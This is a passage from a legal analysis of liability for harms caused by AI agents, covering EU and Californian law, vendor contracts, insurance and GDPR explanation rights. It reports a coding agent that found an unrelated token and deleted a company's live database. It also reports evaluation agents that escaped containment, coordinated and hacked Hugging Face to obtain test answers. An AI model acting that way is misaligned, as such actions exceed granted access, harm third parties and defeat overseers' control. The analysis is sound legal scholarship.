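If X and Y are both liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, and X cannot reduce what it owes the tenant by showing that a third party also contributed. X would have to seek recourse from that party afterwards.

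### Losses outside the Directive

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and destroyed or corrupted data. They cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work, or for data they use even partly for work. If the tenant kept family photographs and client invoices on her laptop, she could claim for the laptop and the photographs but not the invoices.

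The recitals also state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The Directive therefore gives no claim to the refused rental applicant, a job applicant whom a screening agent unfairly rejects, or a shopper whose agent buys a $900 bed. Most decisions by office and shopping agents can cause only these kinds of harm. The Directive leaves other laws intact, so these people can still sue under contract, data protection or discrimination law where one applies.

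In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. The directive would have helped the applicant prove her case, but would not have created a right to compensation for losses her country's law does not cover.

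### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has removed one defence: a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the tenant sued in California, neither the landlord nor any of the three companies could use this defence.

Srinivasan objects that the statute does not specify which of several companies loses this defence, but the wording seems clear enough, since it covers every developer, modifier and user. The larger problem is that removing a defence does not make any of them liable. The tenant must still prove every part of her claim, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. X cannot blame its agent's autonomy, but it can blame Y's estimate. Y can blame X for relying on an estimate, and both can blame the landlord's instructions. The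 tenant gets no compensation if the jury finds that none of them was careless.

If the jury finds two of the companies careless, each is liable under California's ordinary rules for the tenant's whole economic loss, including the cost of her furniture, but only for its own share of non-economic harm such as distress.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, had Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing changes). Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found that its credentials did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It searched for an access token, found one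 in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion command. The command took nine seconds to erase the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

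Abdelwahab gave Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, added a statement from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper.

| Company | What it controlled | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The coding agent, its standing instructions and its safeguards | ABC News asked for comment, but its report included no reply |
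| Anthropic | The model's training and general behaviour | ABC News asked for comment, but its report included no reply |
| Railway | What each token could do, how deletion worked and where it kept backups | A "rogue customer AI" had used a fully authorised token; Railway had since changed its deletion process |
| PocketOS | The agent's task, its project rules, the files it could read and any separate backups | Cursor had broken its own safety rules, and Railway's system had let one command destroy everything |

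PocketOS and Railway disagree mainly about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says nothing warned him that it could also delete live data. He complains that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, including some limited to a single project, but admits that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Both accounts can be true, because limiting a token to one project does not limit what it can do within that project. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the older interface.

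The loss would probably not have happened if the agent had asked before deleting, if the token had had fewer permissions or been out of the agent's reach, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. A separate backup at PocketOS would have greatly reduced the damage. All these failures can count as causes, so a court would have to decide which were careless. The agent later produced a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation that does not match what produced the action.

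If California law applied, AB 316 would prevent Cursor and Anthropic, which developed the AI, and PocketOS, which used it, from arguing that it had acted autonomously. Railway received the command but probably did not develop, modify or use the AI that sent it, so it could still make the "rogue customer AI" argument. That argument would not excuse a carelessly designed deletion process, but it is odd that the statute seems to allow this defence to a tool supplier and not to the other companies.

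PocketOS can sue its suppliers for breach of contract, subject to the contract terms. Its customers do not appear to have had contracts with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic for this service, and their losses were purely economic. *J'Aire* supports their claims less than the refused rental applicant's, because Railway was not doing work for any particular car rental business. The customers would more likely sue PocketOS, which could end up paying for the loss even though it shares responsibility with three larger suppliers. The EU Directive would not help the customers either, because it excludes claims by companies and losses of data used for professional purposes.

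### Crimes that require intent

In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them in an isolated test environment. About 1,200 began using a shared message board, and about 700 eventually helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to testimony in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers. The agents accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

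The company behind this attack is easy to identify, because OpenAI developed the models, started the agents and ran the test environment. Yet it is doubtful that anyone committed a crime, because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. This gap in criminal liability differs from the one that X, Y and Z create, because it arises even when a single company did everything, and better records of who did what would not close it.

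Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, OpenAI could hardly use Perplexity's winning argument that someone else had accessed the computers, since OpenAI was running the agents itself. But prosecutors would have to prove that the access was intentional. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that no human at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone, and that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not use the Act as it stands to bring a charge.

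Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". American law generally holds a company guilty of crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to improve OpenAI's test results, a court could have attributed their intent to the company. But criminal law does not recognise an AI agent as having intent, however deliberate its behaviour looks, so a court cannot attribute an agent's intent to the company in the same way.

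Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks this excuse will stop working. Kajunju argues that only the first company to have such an incident can say it did not know its agents could do this, and that after a third or fourth incident, any further one is at least "knowing". However, knowing that agents sometimes escape is usually closer to recklessness than to intending a particular break-in. One offence in the Act covers recklessly causing damage, but only after intentional unauthorised access. A prosecutor might also argue wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so careless monitoring alone would not be enough.

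*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a similar gap when an agent hires people through platforms such as RentAHuman. In the first scenario, a user gives the agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by committing a crime through hired workers who don't know what they are part of. The user, the workers and the agent may all lack the required intent. In another scenario, a user orders a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents recruit humans. The longer chain may make the case harder to prove, but it doesn't remove the user's intent. English and American law have long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an innocent person. Several companies' agents working together create a gap in intent only if nobody wanted the crime.

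Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is a real possibility in criminal law. In civil law, it could happen only if the companies took reasonable care and no strict liability rule applied.

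Ohm is more optimistic about civil law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles of liability to new situations. He suggested suing under state law for carelessness or defective products, or relying on the consumer-protection statutes, both state and federal, that prohibit businesses from treating people unfairly or deceiving them. Such claims generally don't require proof that a company meant to cause harm. He still wants new legislation, partly because he expects the courts to produce confusing case law first. He favours strict liability for serious physical harm. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also suggested letting victims of AI cyberattacks sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law. That law already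 lets some victims sue, but they have to prove the same intent that a prosecutor would. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill on developers' liability for such attacks.

### Civil suits over the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* avoids the problem of intent by accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and "ignored or missed" signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, OpenAI allegedly told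 Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable, which would rule out Matthias's responsibility gap. Negligence law requires only that OpenAI could have foreseen that weakly contained agents with strong hacking skills might attack someone, even if it could not have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the complaint says go back nearly a decade, make it difficult to argue that it could not have foreseen that risk.

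OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Since the incident, it has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Later improvements count in OpenAI's favour when a judge decides what to order, but they are weak evidence of whether it took enough care in July. Common practice among competitors is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it, because a whole industry can be careless. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, any of them would also find it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

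The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. It is asking for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to Liu.

Neither suit is designed to compensate Hugging Face. Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, though counting misleading statements could make it much larger. Bonta also wants restitution, but under the Unfair Competition Law that covers only money or property a defendant obtained from people, not what a victim spent on cleaning up.

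Hugging Face could bring its own negligence claim for the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defense that its agents acted autonomously, and causation should be fairly simple to prove because only one company was behind the attack. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face's costs are pure economic loss. The owners of the five datasets would have a harder time because copying a file leaves the original intact, and they would have to show what loss the copying caused.

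## How vendor contracts and insurance shift the loss

Courts and statutes determine which company has to pay a victim, but that company's contracts with the others may ultimately shift the loss to one of them, and insurance may then move it to an insurer. Suppliers write most of these contracts, and their standard terms push losses towards the business or person that deployed the agent.

### Terms for using a model

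An agent builder usually depends on a contract with the AI lab that supplies the model. Under the *Commercial Terms of Service* for API access to its Claude models, Anthropic provides the models and their outputs "as is", so it has probably not broken any promise if an output is wrong. The customer must judge whether an output suits the customer's purpose and whether a human should check it first.

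Under the contract, neither party owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and neither owes anything for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data.

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that its use of the models infringes intellectual property, but not to the extent that the claim arises from combining them with "technology or content not provided by Anthropic". Agent builders make such combinations, so this exception could remove much of their protection. The indemnity also would not cover the refused applicant's claim, because her claim is not about intellectual property.

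Customers promise more in return. Anthropic's usage policy also applies to the customer's users, and the customer must cover claims against Anthropic related to a user's breach. If the letting contractor broke such a policy, the start-up could owe the laboratory's legal costs without breaking a rule itself.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's API agreement made customers cover outsiders' claims related to any application they build on its models. The agreement's twelve-month liability cap did not apply to indemnities. OpenAI's indemnity covered intellectual property claims, while the customer's covered almost anything its agent might do to someone who then sues OpenAI. A newer version dates from January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, records the same twelve-month cap, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026)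 records the same exception for indemnities.

### Terms for agents and tools

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send messages and buy things through a user's accounts. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, users are "responsible for actions they take and content they share". Users must set suitable limits, review what the agents do, and raise payment errors with their bank or payment provider. As between OpenAI and the user, the user therefore bears the loss if an agent buys a $900 bed by mistake.

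Smaller platforms have similar clauses. Obot AI's *Terms of Service* make the customer "solely responsible" for deciding to deploy agents that third parties have published through its software. Lyzr makes customers responsible for all actions taken through their accounts. Salesforce's (2025) AI policy, which covers its Agentforce agents, leaves customers to determine whether their use of the technology is safe.

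Tool suppliers also protect themselves. The web-hosting company Vercel now counts third-party tools among a customer's "Authorized Users" in its marketplace terms. According to Vercel's *Updates to legal terms*, these users' actions are "bound to you as the customer". A clause like this would have helped Railway treat the deletion of PocketOS's database as PocketOS's own act.

A tool supplier may in turn have to protect the platform from legal claims. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), a company that connects its service to ChatGPT must cover third-party claims against OpenAI relating to that service. OpenAI's own liability to the company cannot exceed $100.

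Suppose the income-checking firm offers its service as a ChatGPT app, and the letting contractor relies on it to refuse the applicant. OpenAI's terms require the firm to cover the claim if she sues OpenAI, but they don't require anyone to cover it if she sues the contractor, because the firm made its promise only to OpenAI and the contractor's use of the app was "at your own risk". The contractor would have to rely on the firm's terms, which may also disclaim accuracy.

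### Studies of vendor terms

Researchers have mostly studied published terms, because negotiated contracts are usually confidential. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood on 6 November 2025. Pairs of annotators reviewed 21 documents using a list of 59 questions, and an adjudicator helped resolve disagreements. All six companies made users liable for the chatbot's outputs, and none accepted liability itself. None explained how users could control the outputs well enough to meet this responsibility. The French company Mistral also prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it, which could keep regulators from learning about harm.

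In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) analysed 14 documents, last accessed in February 2026, from nine providers of AI coding tools. The providers consistently gave users rights in the output and left them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. They differed more on indemnities. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains required users to cover certain claims against the company. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid. Treude objects that the documents treat delegating work to an agent as ordinary use, so users bear the same responsibility however much the agent did on its own.

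Neither study used a random sample, but the results are so uniform that choosing other well-known products would probably not have changed them much. The results don't show what terms large customers negotiate.

Trade commentary often repeats percentages from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for Stanford's CodeX centre. Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

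| Clause | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Limits the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts or explain how they were chosen, so the small differences mean little. Liability caps are common across the software industry. If the figures are roughly right, AI vendors differ from other software vendors more in how little they promise about the product than in how they cap liability.

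### What a contract cannot change

The applicant did not sign the contracts between the six businesses, so their disclaimers, liability caps and arbitration clauses do not bind her. She may have accepted the rental platform's terms when she applied, and those terms could limit her claim against the platform but probably not her claims against the others.

Contracts cannot always exclude liability, even between the parties. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that certain jurisdictions do not let suppliers exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence, or for some duties under data protection, employment and consumer law. EU law also frees consumers from unfair terms they did not negotiate, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the chatbot terms may well be unfair. That rule does not protect the letting contractor, because it is a business.

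The revised Product Liability Directive prohibits companies from limiting their liability to a victim by contract. It gives them more freedom over recourse among themselves, so a manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek recourse from a small company that supplies it with defective software. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires supplier agreements on information and technical help, but not on who pays for losses.

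### When the client pays and cannot recover

Suppose the heating agent's mistake floods several flats, and the landlord owes his tenants $60,000. He pays company X $500 a month for the agent under terms like Anthropic's, so he can recover at most $6,000 from X and bears the other $54,000 himself. He may recover nothing, because he must first show that X broke the contract or was careless, and X could argue that his payments to tenants are an indirect loss.

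The cap depends on what the customer spends, not on how much damage the agent can do. A property company that paid X $2 million a year could recover the whole $60,000 under the same clause. The landlord with a few flats has the lowest cap and is least able to absorb the loss.

The law firm Clifford Chance expects defective agents to cause losses that technology contracts often exclude, including lost profits, regulatory fines and deleted databases. It also warns that customers may have no contractual right to see an agent's logs. Without them, the landlord might be unable to prove even a $6,000 claim.

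### Insurers add exclusions for AI

The landlord would normally ask his insurer for the rest. Many policies have neither mentioned nor excluded AI. Insurers call this "silent AI" coverage and are now ending it.

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes template wording for much of the industry, has issued optional exclusions for general liability policies, with a January 2026 edition date:

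- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.
- **CG 40 48**, set out in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from policies that cover a company's products and completed work. The Insurance Services Office wrote it as a separate form for those policies.

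The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a trained system that can create content or responses. The harm does not have to come from the content. If X's agent runs on a language model, an insurer could therefore cite CG 40 47 to reject a claim for the flooded flats, even though the damage came from a command to a boiler. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could exclude a defamation claim over the OpenClaw agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer. The exclusions make little difference to the refused applicant, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses anyway.

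In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher reports that CG 40 47 is starting to appear on policies and warns that it could put businesses in breach of contracts that require liability insurance.

Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* finds that insurers are also separately narrowing their cover for cyber incidents, technology companies' professional mistakes, directors' liability and employment claims. A business can hold all four policies and still have a loss that none of them covers. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report in which the insurance start-up AIUC predicts disputes over which policy should pay, with the business blaming the developer and the developer saying that the business configured the agent badly.

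These exclusions also weaken the indemnities in vendor contracts. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* asks what a vendor's indemnity is worth when the vendor has too little insurance to back it. A start-up with no assets can promise to cover any claim. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, suggests that technology companies check whether their professional liability policies exclude obligations they took on by contract. If the start-up's policy does, its indemnity to the laboratory could be unlimited but uninsured.

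### Policies written for AI

A few insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. Munich Re has offered AI insurance since 2018. Its aiSure product pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold or its outputs are discriminatory, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Armilla, whose policies are backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025. In January 2026 it raised the limit to $25 million per organisation and extended its cover for autonomous agents (Armilla, 2026).

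AIUC combines insurance with a technical standard for AI agents and independent audits that test whether agents can be made to fail, leak data or act dangerously. It charges less to insure safer systems. AIUC's policies could cover losses caused by, for example, a sales agent that exposes customers' personal information or a finance assistant that misquotes tax rules (Fortune, 2025).

Liability insurance generally pays only when the insured company is liable or has to defend a claim. It can therefore help a claimant collect compensation, but it doesn't help an applicant who has no legal claim against anyone. Munich Re's product pays based on the model's performance, so it could pay even when no one is liable, but the money would presumably go to the company that bought the policy. Policies are also hard to price because agents are new and insurers have few past claims to learn from.

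### The case for leaving it to contracts

A laboratory that sells access to a model for a fraction of a cent per request does not know whether the model is writing menus or controlling boilers. The business customer does, and can decide whether the task is worth the risk and charge for accepting it. Anthropic's terms accordingly describe its liability limits as "an essential basis of the bargain". If the laboratory had to cover every possible use, customers who use the model to write menus would help pay for the risk of using it to control boilers.

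Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) recommends that each side bear the risks it controls. A vendor would remain liable for a security flaw in its code as delivered and tested, while a customer who changed the code without retesting it would bear the resulting risk. Ordinary defects could fall under the contract's general cap on liability, with higher caps for risks such as breaches of confidentiality.

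This is a sensible way to write a contract, but the letting contractor cannot write its own because it buys a standard product on standard terms. Clifford Chance thinks customers who pay substantial sums can probably negotiate better terms, but buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to. National Law Review advises stronger customers to seek liability caps at a multiple of their fees and indemnities for biased or inaccurate outputs, but expects some vendors to refuse the indemnities.

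The contractor also cannot price risks it cannot see, such as errors in how the income-checking firm matches names. Under Morgan Lewis's principle, the income-checking firm should bear the cost of a wrong match, but standard terms can leave that cost with the contractor. The applicant is even worse off because she has no part in the negotiation.

Competition may improve standard terms. Clifford Chance expects suppliers of agents to offer better terms as adoption grows, as online software suppliers did. In June 2026, the project-management software company Linear added an intellectual property indemnity and extended its liability caps to protect customers too, according to its *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026). A mutual cap limits what a customer can owe its supplier but does not increase what the customer can recover when the supplier's product fails.

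## Why people affected by an agent's decision cannot find anyone to challenge

None of these contracts helps the refused rental applicant get the refusal changed. To do that, she has to:

1. learn that there has been a decision about her (notice)
2. find out who made it (identity)
3. learn why (reasons)
4. find a way to object (route)
5. reach someone who can reverse it (power)

A good complaints procedure is useless to someone who doesn't know which company runs it.

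### Asking each company in turn

Suppose the flat is in the EU. The rental platform sends the applicant a refusal from a no-reply address and gives no reason. She knows she was refused, but if the leasing agent had only ranked the applicants and shown the landlord the top five, she might have heard nothing.

A rental applicant rejected by an AI agent finds the landlord's name in the listing and calls him. He refers her to the letting contractor, where an employee opens the platform's dashboard and reads out "income below threshold". Her payslips show that she earns enough, so she asks where the figure came from, but the employee doesn't know. The platform company says that it only provides software and tells her to ask the contractor.

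Eventually the contractor gets the income-checking firm's name from the platform. The firm searches for her full name and date of birth but finds nothing, because the record that led to her losing the flat is under someone else's name. It tells her in good faith that it has no record of her.

| Party | What it can do for her | Where the challenge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Offer her the flat | Reasons: he never saw any |
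| Letting contractor | Read the dashboard and perhaps override the agent | Reasons: it cannot tell where the income figure came from |
| Rental platform | Name the other companies | Route: it deals with customers, not applicants |
| Start-up | See which steps the agent took | Identity: she has never heard of it |
| Laboratory | Change how the model behaves | Power: it has no say over any tenancy |
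| Income-checking firm | Correct the match | Power: it can fix the record but cannot offer her the flat |
| Payroll-data firm, if the income-checking agent used one | Say what record it sent | Identity: even the contractor may not know its name |

The applicant needs both the landlord and the income-checking firm to act before the landlord lets the flat to someone else. Arroyo and Louis met similar obstacles, though far fewer parties were involved. Arroyo's property manager could not see the record, and Louis's said it could not override the score.

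### Who has to answer under the GDPR

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets the applicant ask for a copy of her data and ask where it came from and who received it. Article 16 lets her have mistakes corrected. The controller, which decides why and how to process the data, must normally respond within a month. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients. A formal request to the contractor could therefore reveal the income-checking firm, if the contractor knows about it.

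A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. It must help the controller answer such requests, but it doesn't have to answer the applicant itself. The platform may therefore have been legally correct to send her back to the contractor.

A company's legal role depends more on what it actually decides than on what its contract calls it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it the controller's role to choose which data to use. A processor that makes such choices becomes a controller. This is awkward to apply when an agent chooses the data. If the leasing agent looks up payroll data without being told to, neither the contractor nor the start-up picked that source, although the contractor set the goal and the start-up built an agent that could choose its own sources.

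One solution is to treat the landlord and the screening company as joint controllers, so that the applicant could exercise her rights against either, whatever they had agreed between themselves. The CJEU has interpreted joint control broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it held that an education company was a joint controller with Facebook because it ran a Facebook page, even though it received only anonymous statistics about visitors. A landlord who commissions screening without seeing the data could also be a joint controller.

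The later *Fashion ID* ruling (2019) limits this approach. A website that embedded Facebook's "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same logic, the landlord and contractor might be responsible for sending the applicant's name to the income-checking firm, but not for how the firm matched it.

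Regulators have recognised the problem but have not resolved it. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office listed the division of controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain among the new risks. It stressed that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. A company therefore can't blame its agent, but someone affected by a decision still doesn't know which company must respond.

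### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German scoring company involved, the CJEU decided whose decision it is when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative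 court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges considered the word broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The judges also considered the score's effect significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

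The CJEU was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The bank might owe OQ that explanation but generally wouldn't have the information to give it. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and avoided it by also placing duties on SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked.

Once the score counts as a decision, it is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising such decisions must provide the same safeguards. More than five years after OQ's complaint, it left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether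 German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

### What an explanation must contain

CK, the customer in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), also waited years. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog.

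Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and the company went to court, citing trade secrets. In 2019 the court found that the company had broken the GDPR by telling CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK had to sue again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she needed the data used, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and scores from other cases for comparison.

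The CJEU took a more practical view in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may help, but handing over an algorithm is not enough. A controller that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. A national law such as Austria's may not exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule.

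A useful explanation for the applicant would be that the leasing agent asked a named firm for her income, the firm reported €1,400 a month, and she would have passed at €2,100. She could see at once that the figure was wrong. She doesn't need to know why the language model chose particular words, which may be impossible to find out. An inaccurate account from the model would not meet the test, so the start-up would need a log of the agent's actions.

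The income-checking firm might object that the record contains another person's salary. Under the ruling, it would have to show the record to the regulator or court. That should not be necessary, because the firm can tell the applicant that the date of birth on the record is not hers without revealing what the other person earns.

### How far along the chain SCHUFA reaches

The income-checking firm closely resembles SCHUFA. The leasing agent refuses anyone whose income the firm reports as too low, so the report effectively decides the application. The firm could argue that the CJEU ruled only on scores that predict whether someone will pay. That reading seems too narrow, because the judges relied on the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes evaluating a person's economic situation. The ruling would probably make the firm responsible for its own decision, but it would not release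 the contractor from responsibility. The leasing agent sends refusals without human involvement, so whoever controls its use is also making automated decisions.

The reasoning is much weaker for a payroll-data firm that only supplied a salary figure, because it evaluated nobody and so probably made no decision under Article 22. The applicant still has rights to access and correction, which don't depend on a decision. The income-checking firm must also give her any available information about where it got the data. But if the payroll firm holds the record as a processor for an employer, it may refer her to a business she has never worked for.

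The laboratory is also unlikely to be the decision-maker. Its model processes her application, but normally on the start-up's behalf, and the start-up's instructions and the contractor's criteria determine what the model does with it.

The problem is more serious when an agent combines many sources. Suppose it consults ten services about an applicant's income, rental history, online reviews and so on, but doesn't draw strongly on any single answer. None of the suppliers has then made a decision under SCHUFA. The company using the agent would have made one, but it may be unable to explain the ten answers. The CJEU was worried about the same gap, though here it involves more companies. A court could extend the ruling to inputs that are decisive only in combination, but a supplier might then have to explain a refusal it barely influenced.

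SCHUFA also knew what banks did with its scores, but a firm that answers requests from unfamiliar agents may not know whether its answer will decide a tenancy application or only be recorded in a spreadsheet. Its legal role would depend on how another company's agent used the answer, and could change from one request to the next. The firm could reduce this uncertainty by requiring customers to state their purpose, as credit bureaus often do.

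Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would have let companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. The amendment was part of a package on data rules, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that amended the AI Act. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft from the member states had dropped this change. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they are now entering negotiations on the final text.

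### Explanations under the AI Act

The AI Act's separate right to an explanation, as currently set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so it could help someone whose application a human rejected after reading an AI system's recommendation.

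The right to an explanation would help the rental applicant less. It covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Tenant selection isn't on the list, so she would first have to show that the leasing agent assesses creditworthiness, which is. The right binds only the deployer, here the letting contractor, which knows little about how the income-checking firm matched her. It also gives her no right to have the decision changed, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

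The right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act formally already exists, though its start date is confusing. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) told consumers that the article would apply from 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Digital Omnibus left the Act's general start date unchanged, and the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86.

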